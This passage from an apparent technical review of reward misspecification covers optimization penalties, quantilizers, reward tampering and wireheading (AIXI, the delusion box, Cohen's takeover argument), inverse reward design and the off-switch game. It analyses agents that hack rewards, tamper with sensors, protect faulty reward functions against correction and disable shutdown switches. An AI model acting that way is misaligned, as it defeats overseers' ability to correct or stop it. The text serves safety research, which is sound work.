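In best-of-n sampling, optimization pressure grows slowly with n, since the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the true score would peak at about 1,400 samples and would not return to its starting level until about 200 billion. The method also shares the quantilizer's guarantee. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, so its probability of being chosen is at most n times its probability in a single sample. Taking the best of ten therefore raises the expected amount of any harm at most tenfold.

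Gao and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning, as many developers do. In their experiments, the true score at a given distance from the original model was no better with the penalty than without it, so the penalty worked like early stopping.

Researchers later looked for methods that don't need such careful tuning. Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n sampling suffers from reward hacking when n is large. They also designed a sampling method that penalizes a different divergence, and proved that its performance does not degrade with more computation.

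The designer must be able to measure the true score to find the peak of the curve. Gao and colleagues could measure it because they had chosen a model to define it. The true score may also decline with little warning. *Embedded Agency* describes four ways a proxy can diverge from its target and suggests that they tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization. The last involves adversaries, who have a reason to behave well until testing is over, so a designer who gradually increases optimization and watches for problems could miss it.

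### Penalties on where the agent goes

The usual penalty for language models compares the agent's choice of words, or more generally its actions, with the original policy's. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue in *Correlated Proxies* that the penalty should instead compare how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there.

The difference is large when one action has lasting consequences. Suppose a robot starts beside a one-way door and will take 1,000 steps. The reference policy goes through the door 1 percent of the time, while the new policy goes through 99 percent of the time and otherwise behaves identically. The KL divergence for that one choice is about 4.5, or only 0.0045 per step when averaged over all 1,000 steps. Yet the robot now spends nearly all its time in a room that the reference policy rarely entered. Conversely, a robot that used either hand equally often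 and now always uses the left has changed its action probabilities at every step without going anywhere new.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence between visit frequencies. If μ(s, a) is the share of time that the new policy spends taking action a in state s, and μ_ref(s, a) is the reference policy's share, then

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ_ref(s, a) − 1

For the door, this is about 97. Their guarantee assumes that R̂ and R_O have a correlation of r, above zero, over the situations that the reference policy visits. If each gain is measured in standard deviations of its own reward under that policy,

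gain in R_O ≥ (1/r) × [gain in R̂ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The proof divides the proxy into a part proportional to R_O and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder averages zero under the reference policy, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much a change in visits can raise that average. The square root in the formula is that limit, so any proxy gain above it must come from R_O.

With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, a χ² of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. If the agent had to move as far as χ² = 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound would be −0.25, so improvement would no longer be guaranteed. In four realistic settings, including the training of a language model, this penalty reduced reward hacking more effectively than the usual one.

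### When a penalty has no grip

A KL penalty can fail completely if extreme errors in the reward are not rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows this for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size grows.

Suppose that under the original policy, the proxy exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The agent shifts a small fraction δ of its behavior to outcomes where the proxy exceeds t and leaves the rest unchanged. Its expected proxy reward rises by roughly δt or more, while the KL divergence from the original policy is at most δ log(t³) = 3δ log t. If t is a million and δ is one in a thousand, the proxy reward rises by at least about 1,000, but the divergence is only about 0.04, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two samples from the original policy.

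Since t grows much faster than log t, the agent can always find a t large enough to make the trade worthwhile, however heavy the penalty. If the probability fell as e⁻ᵗ instead, the divergence would be roughly as large as the gain, and a strong enough penalty would restrain the agent.

Kwa and colleagues then examine the effect on R_O when the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is not heavy-tailed. In this case, an enormous proxy reward almost always comes from an enormous error, so the policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while doing no better under R_O than the original policy. Under these assumptions, the resulting policy is more useless than harmful, but a real proxy's errors may not be independent of harm.

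They also examined openly available reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, which may help explain why KL penalties have worked as well as they have. Many other quantities have heavy tails, so KL penalties might work less well with a future reward based on one of them, such as money earned.

The other limits work better in this example. The same diversion has a χ² of about a trillion, so a chi-squared penalty would prevent it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise the probability of those outcomes from one in 10¹⁸ to at most one in 10¹⁷. The designer could also cap the proxy reward, since a bounded reward has no heavy tail. The cap would have to be low enough that reaching it was not worth a large departure.

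### The price

Limiting an agent's rare disasters with a quantilizer also limits its rare successes, because the quantilizer's inequality holds for every action, good or bad. If one in a billion research plans drawn from a trusted distribution would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose such a plan at most once in a hundred million draws. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that constraining capability also limits the value an AI system can produce, and they call for methods that reduce the risk without this loss.

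The can robot shows the same loss on a small scale. If the reference policy is to search when the battery is high and wait when it is low, any policy that searches on a low battery has infinite KL and chi-squared divergence from it. Penalizing either divergence would stop the robot from exploiting a reward that doesn't count rescues against it. But the reference policy also never recharges, so the penalty rules out recharging too, and the robot's return stays at 11.8 when 13.8 was possible.

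*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a review of safety methods, argues that a general limit on optimization is unlikely to be worth the lost performance, because it weakens all of the agent's planning along with the harmful part. The review presents limiting the planning horizon as more promising, since this preserves short-term performance. An agent trained this way learns nothing from outcomes beyond the horizon, so it has no incentive to develop elaborate plans whose benefits come later. The review reports that Farquhar and colleagues (2025) combined such training with an overseer's approval of individual steps, which prevented multi-step hacks, including in a programming task where the agent writes tests and then the code that must pass them. The overseer has to supply the foresight the agent lacks, so the method works only as well as the overseer can judge a step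 in advance.

### Proposals to cap capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed comparing companies' models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers would commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. OpenAI's leaders backed the idea on November 30 but did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called perplexity an excellent research tool but said it covers only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text,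 and not the reinforcement learning that follows. A Chinese news report on the reply, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), gives the example of GPT-4.5, which predicted text better than o3 but scored lower on a measure of overall capability (137 compared with 149), so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the less capable model first. Kaplan also objected that a company could make its perplexity look worse at almost no cost, and that the limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, where flawed training environments had already contributed to some recent incidents.

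The theorems limit how far an agent moves from trusted behavior in pursuit of a particular proxy. Perplexity involves neither a proxy nor a trusted policy, so staying below a perplexity limit does not bound any expected cost. Two companies could start from models with equal perplexity and then apply very different amounts of pressure through reinforcement learning, the kind of pressure Gao and colleagues measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity despite being almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress in between came after pretraining.

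A cap on perplexity is closer to a limit on what the agent knows. Marklund and colleagues interpret early stopping and penalties similarly, as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment, and the catastrophe they describe requires an agent that knows its environment very well. But their theorem gives no threshold for how much knowledge is too much, and no one has derived a safe level of perplexity from it. The companies would have to choose the level by judgment. They would also have to choose it quickly, because according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

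## Agents that can act on their own reward signal

The theorems so far assume that an agent may exploit a mistake in its reward but cannot change how the reward is computed or delivered. Now suppose the can robot's designer correctly specifies the reward as R_O, and a sensor on the bin counts the cans. If the robot holds its gripper in front of the sensor, the sensor registers two cans at every step, and holding still uses no battery. With γ = 0.9, this gives the robot a return of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. The best policy that doesn't tamper with the sensor gives 13.8, so a robot that maximizes the reward it receives will keep its gripper there forever, and the designer gets no cans.

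*Reward tampering*, which many researchers call *wireheading*, means raising reward by changing the process that produces or delivers it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) explains that a designer can fix a reward that measures the wrong thing by specifying it better, but that a better specification doesn't help if the agent controls the measurement. In that case, the designer needs an agent that cannot control its reward signal or does not try to.

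### AIXI

Hutter introduced AIXI, the standard model of an unbounded reward maximizer, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. At each step AIXI outputs an action and receives an input e, which contains an observation and a reward r. It starts with no knowledge of its environment. It gives each program that could be producing its inputs a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits. A program 10 bits longer than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI discards each program that fails to reproduce what has happened so far, and the remaining weights give a probability ξ for every possible next input. The value of taking action a after history h is

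v(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [r + max v(h′, a′)]

The sum covers every possible input e, h′ is the history with a and e added, and the maximum is over the next action a′. AIXI carries this calculation forward to the end of its planning horizon and takes the action with the highest value. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore, because the calculation already includes what it might learn. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can finish calculating ξ.

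AIXI's formula does not contain the designer's rule for giving reward. AIXI has only the rewards it has received, and "the designer gives reward for cans" is one of many hypotheses about them.

Unlimited computation also does not give AIXI full knowledge. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says nobody should want to ride in a car that AIXI drives, because other agents start out knowing far more about Earth. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but it generally does not learn the value of actions it never tries. The paper adds that some choices of starting weights make AIXI misbehave drastically. An AIXI that never put anything in front of the sensor might never learn that doing so works.

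### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what agents like AIXI would do if they could control their own inputs. In its setup, a *delusion box* sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a short program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent receives the result. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

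They considered four agents, which differ in what they maximize and in how they weigh the future:

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward in its input | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal early, as judged from its observations | Produces the observations that meet the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Produces inputs that are easy to predict |
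| Knowledge-seeking | The number of hypotheses it can rule out | Does not use the box consistently |

The agents do not know at first that the box exists, but they don't need to be certain of it to try using it. Let P be the probability that the reinforcement learning agent assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trying to use the box has an expected reward of at least P, while not trying has an expected reward of at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes the maximum reward in every world without a box. So the agent tries to use the box once P is above 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds when r̄ is one half.

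The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence because its goal loses half its value with each step of delay. If honest work takes ten steps and the box can fake the result in three, the box is worth P/8 to the agent and honest work is worth at most 1/1,024, so a probability P of 1 in 128 is enough.

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because inputs it had written itself would teach it little about the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best suited to the real world. But its objective has no term for R_O, so a designer cannot use it to collect cans.

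"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" also considers a world that can read and rewrite the agent's program. A reinforcement learning agent with a delusion box can then lose its perfect reward only if something alters its program. In a simple case where the only alternative program earns nothing, the agent maximizes reward by keeping its original program intact for as long as possible, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Because it needs to falsify only its reward, it can still observe the world and watch for threats. Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world around them.

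The designer's choice of reward makes no difference for such an agent. R_O and its negative lead to the same behavior, because the agent overwrites either one with the maximum. Sorg's tie also makes the reward irrelevant, but in that case the designer can install the best policy whatever the reward is, whereas here the designer cannot use the reward to influence the agent at all.

Ring and Orseau offer arguments instead of full proofs, and they assume that the agent has explored enough to give the box a high probability. Their conclusions depend heavily on that assumption because AIXI has difficulty with actions it never tries.

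### The argument that advanced agents intervene in their reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to replace this assumption with an argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Cohen went through the argument's premises in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, and in an interview with Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

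Their example assumes away the problem of writing a good reward. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. Two hypotheses explain everything the agent has seen. Reward may equal the number on the box, or it may equal the number the camera sees. The designer wants the agent to act on the first, but the two numbers have always been the same. The argument then needs six premises:

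1. A sufficiently advanced agent thinks of hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it pays for information that is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not begin with a strong bias toward the hypothesis that the designer prefers.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
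6. It can beat a less capable opponent whenever winning is possible.

The first three premises give the agent a reason to find out which hypothesis is true, and the fourth makes it able to. It could put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward would then match the number on the paper, which would refute the first hypothesis.

The value of this test depends on the agent's horizon. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 per step, control of the camera's view would earn 1, and the agent assigns the camera hypothesis a probability of 1 percent. The expected gain from testing is then 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 for each remaining step. If the test uses up one unit of reward, it is worth running when more than about 333 steps remain. An agent that plans five steps ahead will therefore skip a test that an agent planning a million steps ahead will run.

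The last two premises lead to the catastrophe. Once the agent knows that the camera's view determines its reward, it has an incentive to control that view for as long as possible. People might interfere, so a perfect maximizer would use any available resource to make interference slightly less likely. In Cohen's example, the agent raises the probability of maximum reward over the next million years from 0.999999 to 0.9999999, perhaps by building defenses against comets. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as a competition for energy that leaves people too little to grow food.

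One interviewer objected that the agent could more easily alter its own code and stop there. Cohen replied that the agent would expect people to shut it down the next day. That answer works for an agent that values distant rewards and maximizes exactly. An agent satisfied with a probability of 0.999999 would have no reason to go further, though even that level might require extensive control over people.

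### Where the premises can fail

Critics of the first premise doubt that trained agents try to obtain reward at all. A later section covers this objection. The other premises can fail for particular kinds of agent, several of which Cohen's essay discusses.

The third premise does not hold for chess programs. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning at chess is far simpler than one that includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. A chess program may never give much weight to the second hypothesis, and it would have trouble testing it through chess moves. An agent that runs a business already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers, so the second hypothesis adds little complexity.

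The other interviewer suggested teaching the agent the right hypothesis by covering the camera a few times and pressing a button to signal that those rewards did not count. But the agent could then conclude that reward equals what the camera records whenever nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis fits the new data equally well, but it is slightly more complicated, and Cohen thinks it may be worth studying whether designers could add enough such complications to make the agent disregard the camera.

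Cohen's pessimistic agent and a quantilizer both violate the second premise. The fourth is weaker when the agent's horizon is short, as the calculation shows, or when the agent stops learning before it can run the test. To avoid the fifth, Cohen would seal the agent and its operator in a room for each episode and end the episode if anything breached the seal, so that nothing the agent did outside could raise its reward before the episode ended. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* presents this design as an alternative to AIXI, which, according to the paper, would probably end up hijacking its reward.

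Cohen expects few developers to accept these restrictions unless they have this argument in mind, because each restriction makes the agent less useful. The essay gives at most a 10 percent chance that every dangerously advanced agent whose builders are not trying to avoid the problem will fail to meet at least one premise. That figure is a personal judgment. The premises are more informative because a designer can check them against a particular agent.

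The agents discussed so far tamper because tampering increases their reward, but a limited learner may tamper even when it doesn't. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies a *homeostatic* reward, which rewards an agent for keeping an internal quantity near a target. The paper proves an upper bound on the return from this signal and finds that a standard learning algorithm still wireheads it. It attributes this to the learner rather than to the signal's optimum, so removing a perfect maximizer's incentive to tamper does not protect every weaker agent.

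### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for agents that have no reason to tamper however capable they become. They doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would keep working, since a capable enough agent may get around most defenses. They analyze incentives with diagrams of cause and effect. For the can robot, a simplified one looks like this:

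```
action ───> cans collected ───> sensor reading ───> reward
   │                                  ^               ^
   ├── tamper with the sensor ────────┘               │
   └── rewrite the reward function ───────────────────┘
```

An agent can have an incentive to change something only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to whatever it maximizes. The designer wants the robot to use the top path. On the middle path, the robot tampers with the reward function's input, and on the bottom path, it tampers with the function itself.

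To remove the bottom path, the agent can score its plans with the reward function it has now. Write Θₜ for the function installed at time t and Sₜ for the state. An ordinary agent planning at time k maximizes the first sum below, and a *current-reward* agent maximizes the second:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) and Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), over future times t

The agent's future actions cannot change Θₖ, so rewriting the reward function no longer raises the score. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can modify any part of themselves.

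Another question is how the agent treats changes that people make to its reward function. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that contains rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user will correct the function if the agent walks past, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles.

- An ordinary reward maximizer changes the function to reward both and collects both.
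- A current-reward agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behavior avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks.
- A current-reward agent that plans as if it would always follow its present function neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles. The user corrects it, and it collects diamonds.

The second agent protects a mistake in its reward function because it can tell that a corrected version would stop collecting rocks. The third makes a false assumption about its future, which makes it indifferent to correction. It also won't protect its reward function from accidents, so the designer has to decide whether those accidents are a greater danger than an agent that resists correction.

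These results require the reward function to affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read it, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them to cooperate. Cohen calls tampering with the reward function a phantom problem for agents that plan with a model, because an agent that already has the function doesn't need to model it as something its actions could change.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

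An agent that optimizes its current reward function may still tamper with its observations. Ring and Orseau noted that Schmidhuber's self-modifying program would still use the delusion box, and Cohen expects a current-reward agent to seize control of its observations. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed to prevent this by defining utility over the model of the environment that the agent learns from its observations and actions. If a robot puts its gripper in front of the sensor, its model accounts for that action and predicts a high count and an empty bin. The utility depends on the bin, so the high count doesn't raise it.

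The returns from a high battery show what each method changes. Suppose the robot could also rewrite its reward function to pay 10 at every step and then sit still, and ignore the time that either trick takes:

| Plan | Reward as received | Current function, applied to predicted sensor readings | Current function, applied to predicted cans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect cans | 13.8 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Hold the gripper at the sensor | 20 | 20 | 0 |
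| Rewrite the function and sit still | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Honest work is the best plan only in the last column, which combines both remedies. If the reward depended on the agent's beliefs but the agent still maximized whatever reward function was installed later, it would still benefit from rewriting that function.

When the two remedies are combined, the reward function has to identify the cans within the agent's model of the world. The diamond maximizer raised the same problem of tying a goal to a world model. According to Everitt and colleagues, if an agent doesn't tamper with its model, its beliefs keep a stable relation to the world, so a designer can in principle interpret them. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is complete. If no camera ever shows the inside of the bin, the agent cannot tell whether the bin holds cans. Neither remedy corrects an error in R_O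 itself.

Cohen objects that the method works only in a known environment, so the designer would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand. Hibbard's design is meant to avoid this by having the agent learn its model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* answers the concern about accuracy by arguing that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is a fair reply, but it does not help anyone identify the cans in a learned model.

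### Universal agents with utility functions

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter cite the argument about intervening in reward as a reason to have AIXI maximize a utility function over histories rather than reward. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that events late enough in a history can change its utility only slightly. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent can collect a utility of 1 − 1/t once, at a time t of its choosing. Waiting one more step before collecting is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing.

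Making the goal part of the agent, instead of a signal from outside, doesn't stop the agent from tampering with its input. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a utility function over its observations, and it uses the delusion box, which lets it alter those observations. A utility function over histories could penalize this tampering, because histories also record actions. Everitt and colleagues prove that a suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. But the function in their proof, like Sorg's R_π, rewards following a policy that the designer must already know.

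A utility function also needs a value for histories that end. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop producing inputs, and no algorithm can filter them all out. Such a stop can be interpreted as the agent's death or as a gap in its knowledge. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment where a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but has an even chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on, so repeating the safe action forever is worth 1. If a stop means death and no further reward, repeating the risky action is worth 2/3, and the agent avoids it. If a stop means ignorance, and the agent assumes it will then receive the lowest reward the environment can give, which is 1 per step, repeating the risky action is worth 4/3, and the agent chooses it.

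## Learning the objective instead of fixing it in advance

Someone who asks a colleague to collect cans doesn't need to add that half-full ones should stay on the desks, because the colleague can work out what the person meant. If a capable agent could do the same with a badly written reward, more capability might reduce the harm from a misstatement instead of increasing it. The agent would have to treat R̂ as evidence about R_O rather than as the definition of its goal.

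### The stated reward as evidence

Singh and Sorg's work on the optimal reward problem assumes a limited agent whose designer knows what good behavior is. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes a limited designer, who has a few situations in mind and writes a reward that works well in those. The reward is then good evidence about what the designer wants in those situations and weak evidence about anything else.

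Suppose the agent knows the training environment that the designer had in mind. Write J_O(R̂) for the return, under R_O, of the behavior that R̂ produces there. The model assumes that the designer writes R̂ with probability

P(R̂ | R_O) = exp(β J_O(R̂)) / Σ exp(β J_O(R′))

The sum covers every reward R′ that the designer might have written. The number β measures the designer's skill. At zero the designer picks at random, and as β grows the designer almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the agent's belief about R_O:

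P(R_O | R̂) ∝ P(R̂ | R_O) × P(R_O)

In a small example with β = 1, a robot must cross a field to a target, and each step beyond the shortest route lowers the reward by 1. The reward also includes a weight for each grass square and each red square on the route. The true weight is 0 or −1 for grass and −10, 0 or +10 for red, and the robot's prior gives all six combinations equal probability. The designer's test field has no red squares. Its straight route crosses three grass squares, and a dirt route is one step longer. The designer sets the weights to −1 for grass and 0 for red, so the robot takes the dirt route.

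If grass really has a weight of −1, the dirt route is worth −1 and the grass route −3. Three of the six possible rewards lead to each route, so the designer would write this particular one with probability e⁻¹/(3e⁻¹ + 3e⁻³) ≈ 0.29. If grass is harmless, the routes are worth −1 and 0, and the probability is e⁻¹/(3e⁻¹ + 3) ≈ 0.09. The weight on red affects neither number. The robot's beliefs become:

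| | Red is −10 | Red is 0 | Red is +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass is −1 | 25.5% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Grass is 0 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

The robot has learned that the designer probably dislikes grass but has learned nothing about red, even though the designer wrote down a number for it.

The robot now enters a field where the straight route crosses one red square and the way around takes two extra steps. A robot that takes its reward literally goes straight. So does a robot that maximizes expected reward over the table, because the average weight on red is also 0. To avoid the red square, the robot has to plan for the worst weight it considers plausible. It then compares −10 for crossing with −2 for the detour and goes around. If the designer had tested the robot in this second field and still written 0, the robot could be much more confident that red is not worth −10. A designer who knew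 that red was worth −10 would hardly ever write a reward that sent the robot across it, so the probability of −10 would fall from one in three to about one in 3,000.

### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this by counting how often a simulated robot entered lava. The robot was supposed to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The designer's training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, but the test maps were 5 percent lava, which the designer had forgotten about.

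When each kind of terrain had its own sensor, the robot that optimized its reward as written often drove through lava, while the robot that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning reliably avoided it. In another version, two sensors had always given matching readings during training, but one of them registered lava as the target and the other did not. The robot using inverse reward design could not determine which sensor the designer cared about, so it went to a target that both sensors registered.

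In the harder versions, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 numbers describing each square. If the designer fitted the reward directly to those numbers, inference worked about as well as before. If the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, both robots did much worse, because the classifier labeled some of the lava as target.

Worst-case planning has a drawback, because the robot would avoid a pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to matter more than this kind of planning. In the example, a robot that learned the weight on red before choosing its route would go around if the weight was −10 and straight otherwise. It would average (−2 + 0 + 10)/3 ≈ 2.7, compared with 0 if it went straight without asking. Asking about grass would not help in a field that has none. A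 more capable robot is better at working out which question to ask and how useful the answer would be.

But the robot can only choose among the rewards it considers possible. If it assumes that reward is a weighted sum of a square's color values, there may be no weights that penalize lava and nothing else. More computation would then make it more certain of the wrong reward that best fits its evidence.

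### Games with a shared objective

An *assistance game* treats asking the human questions and doing the task as a single problem. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines it as a game in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, which only the human knows. Because they share the reward, the assistant has a reason to learn what the human wants. The idea dates from 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and others developed it in 2016 under the name *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*.

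In the best joint strategy, the human teaches and the robot interprets the human's actions as hints. Someone who wants the mugs washed might carry a mug to the sink first, even though a plate was closer, because the robot will take the hint. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this exchange and notes that computing the full strategy is still too slow for a robot in use, despite an exponential improvement over the obvious method. More computing power would help with that, but it would not stop a robot from seeing a hint when a person just picked up the nearest dish. Some researchers suspect that robots that look for hints are more sensitive to mistakes about how people behave.

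Early experiments used small grids with around ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

### When a robot should let a person switch it off

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a very small assistance game to study whether an agent would accept correction. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's incentive to wait is

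Δ = E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where p(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U.

Suppose the can robot is deciding whether to clear a desk. It estimates a 70 percent chance that the desk holds only rubbish, in which case clearing it is worth 10, and a 30 percent chance that it holds important papers, in which case clearing it is worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. If the robot waits and the person always decides correctly, the outcome is worth 10 when the desk holds rubbish and 0 when it holds papers, for an average of 7. So Δ is 6, and the robot does best by leaving its off switch alone.

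Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a person always decides correctly whether to switch a robot off, the robot never expects to do worse by waiting for that decision. It expects to do better if it thinks its planned action could be either good or bad, because it learns about the action's value from the person's decision. If the switch went off at random, the robot would have no reason to wait.

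People also make mistakes. Let the person decide wrongly with probability e, whichever case is true. In the example, waiting is then worth 7 − 13e, which is more than 1 as long as e is below 46 percent. The limit drops quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that clearing is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect person | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
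|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Any error at all |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the last row in general. They also give a formula for beliefs that follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × (average slope of p) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot)

The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person responds strongly to U. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. The paper's example of a robot that should not wait is a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. The car knows what to do, and the toddler would press a big red button for no reason.

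An agent that learns more about what people want will defer to them less. That is fine if it has learned correctly, since the agent and the person share an objective and the agent ignores only bad advice. A designer could keep the agent deferential by building in more doubt than the evidence supports, but this would make it less useful. If the actual chance of rubbish is 99 percent and the person errs 10 percent of the time, a robot that puts the chance at 70 percent will wait for the person and produce about 8.9 on average, when acting would have produced 9.7.

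### Where deference breaks down

The table assumes that the robot's probabilities are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents scenarios in which a programmer's error in the robot's set of possible rewards removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the programmer left out the possibility that papers matter, the robot is in the bottom row of the table from the start. When the person reaches for the off switch, the robot concludes that the person is making a mistake, and the switch fails in the case the designer wanted it for.

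*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent may not value learning at all, or may not be certain that it will learn the person's actual preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a way to find out U besides asking the person might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. More capable agents have more such alternatives. Freedman and Gleave (2022) showed that the result also depends on the agent losing nothing by asking. In the 99 percent row, waiting gains only 0.2, so an agent that would lose more than that from the delay would have reason to skip the question.

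A further problem appears when the robot knows things that the person does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with a piece of code for deleting files. The code works on either the old or the new version of the operating system. Only the assistant knows which kind of code it is, and only the person knows which system the computer has. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

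| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old system | 3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the person does best to refuse on the old system, where running the code averages −1, and to agree on the new one, where it averages 2. The overall average is then 1. The assistant can raise this to 7/4 by asking only about code written for the new system and running code written for the old system without asking, since the worst result of running that code is −1. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

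Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if the assistant knows everything the person knows. The second case matters more as agents improve. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information or letting the two exchange short messages can make the assistant defer less.

### Many rewards fit the same behavior

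An agent in any of these games has to infer R_O from what people do. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) find that, for most kinds of data, many rewards fit equally well even with unlimited data. This is often harmless. For example, someone who watches an optimal can collector cannot distinguish R_O from a shaped version of it, but both lead to the same optimal policies in that environment.

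The ambiguity becomes dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose a can-collecting robot searches on a low battery, and the battery is equally likely to last or die. The reward R_O is 2 if it lasts and −3 if it dies, for an average of −0.5. A learned reward that gives −11 if the battery lasts and +10 if it dies has the same average, so every policy has the same return under both rewards, and no demonstration in this environment can expose the error. If the battery then wears out and dies nine times in ten, searching on a low battery averages −2.5 under R_O but 7.9 under the learned reward. A robot following the learned reward will therefore run its battery flat whenever it can.

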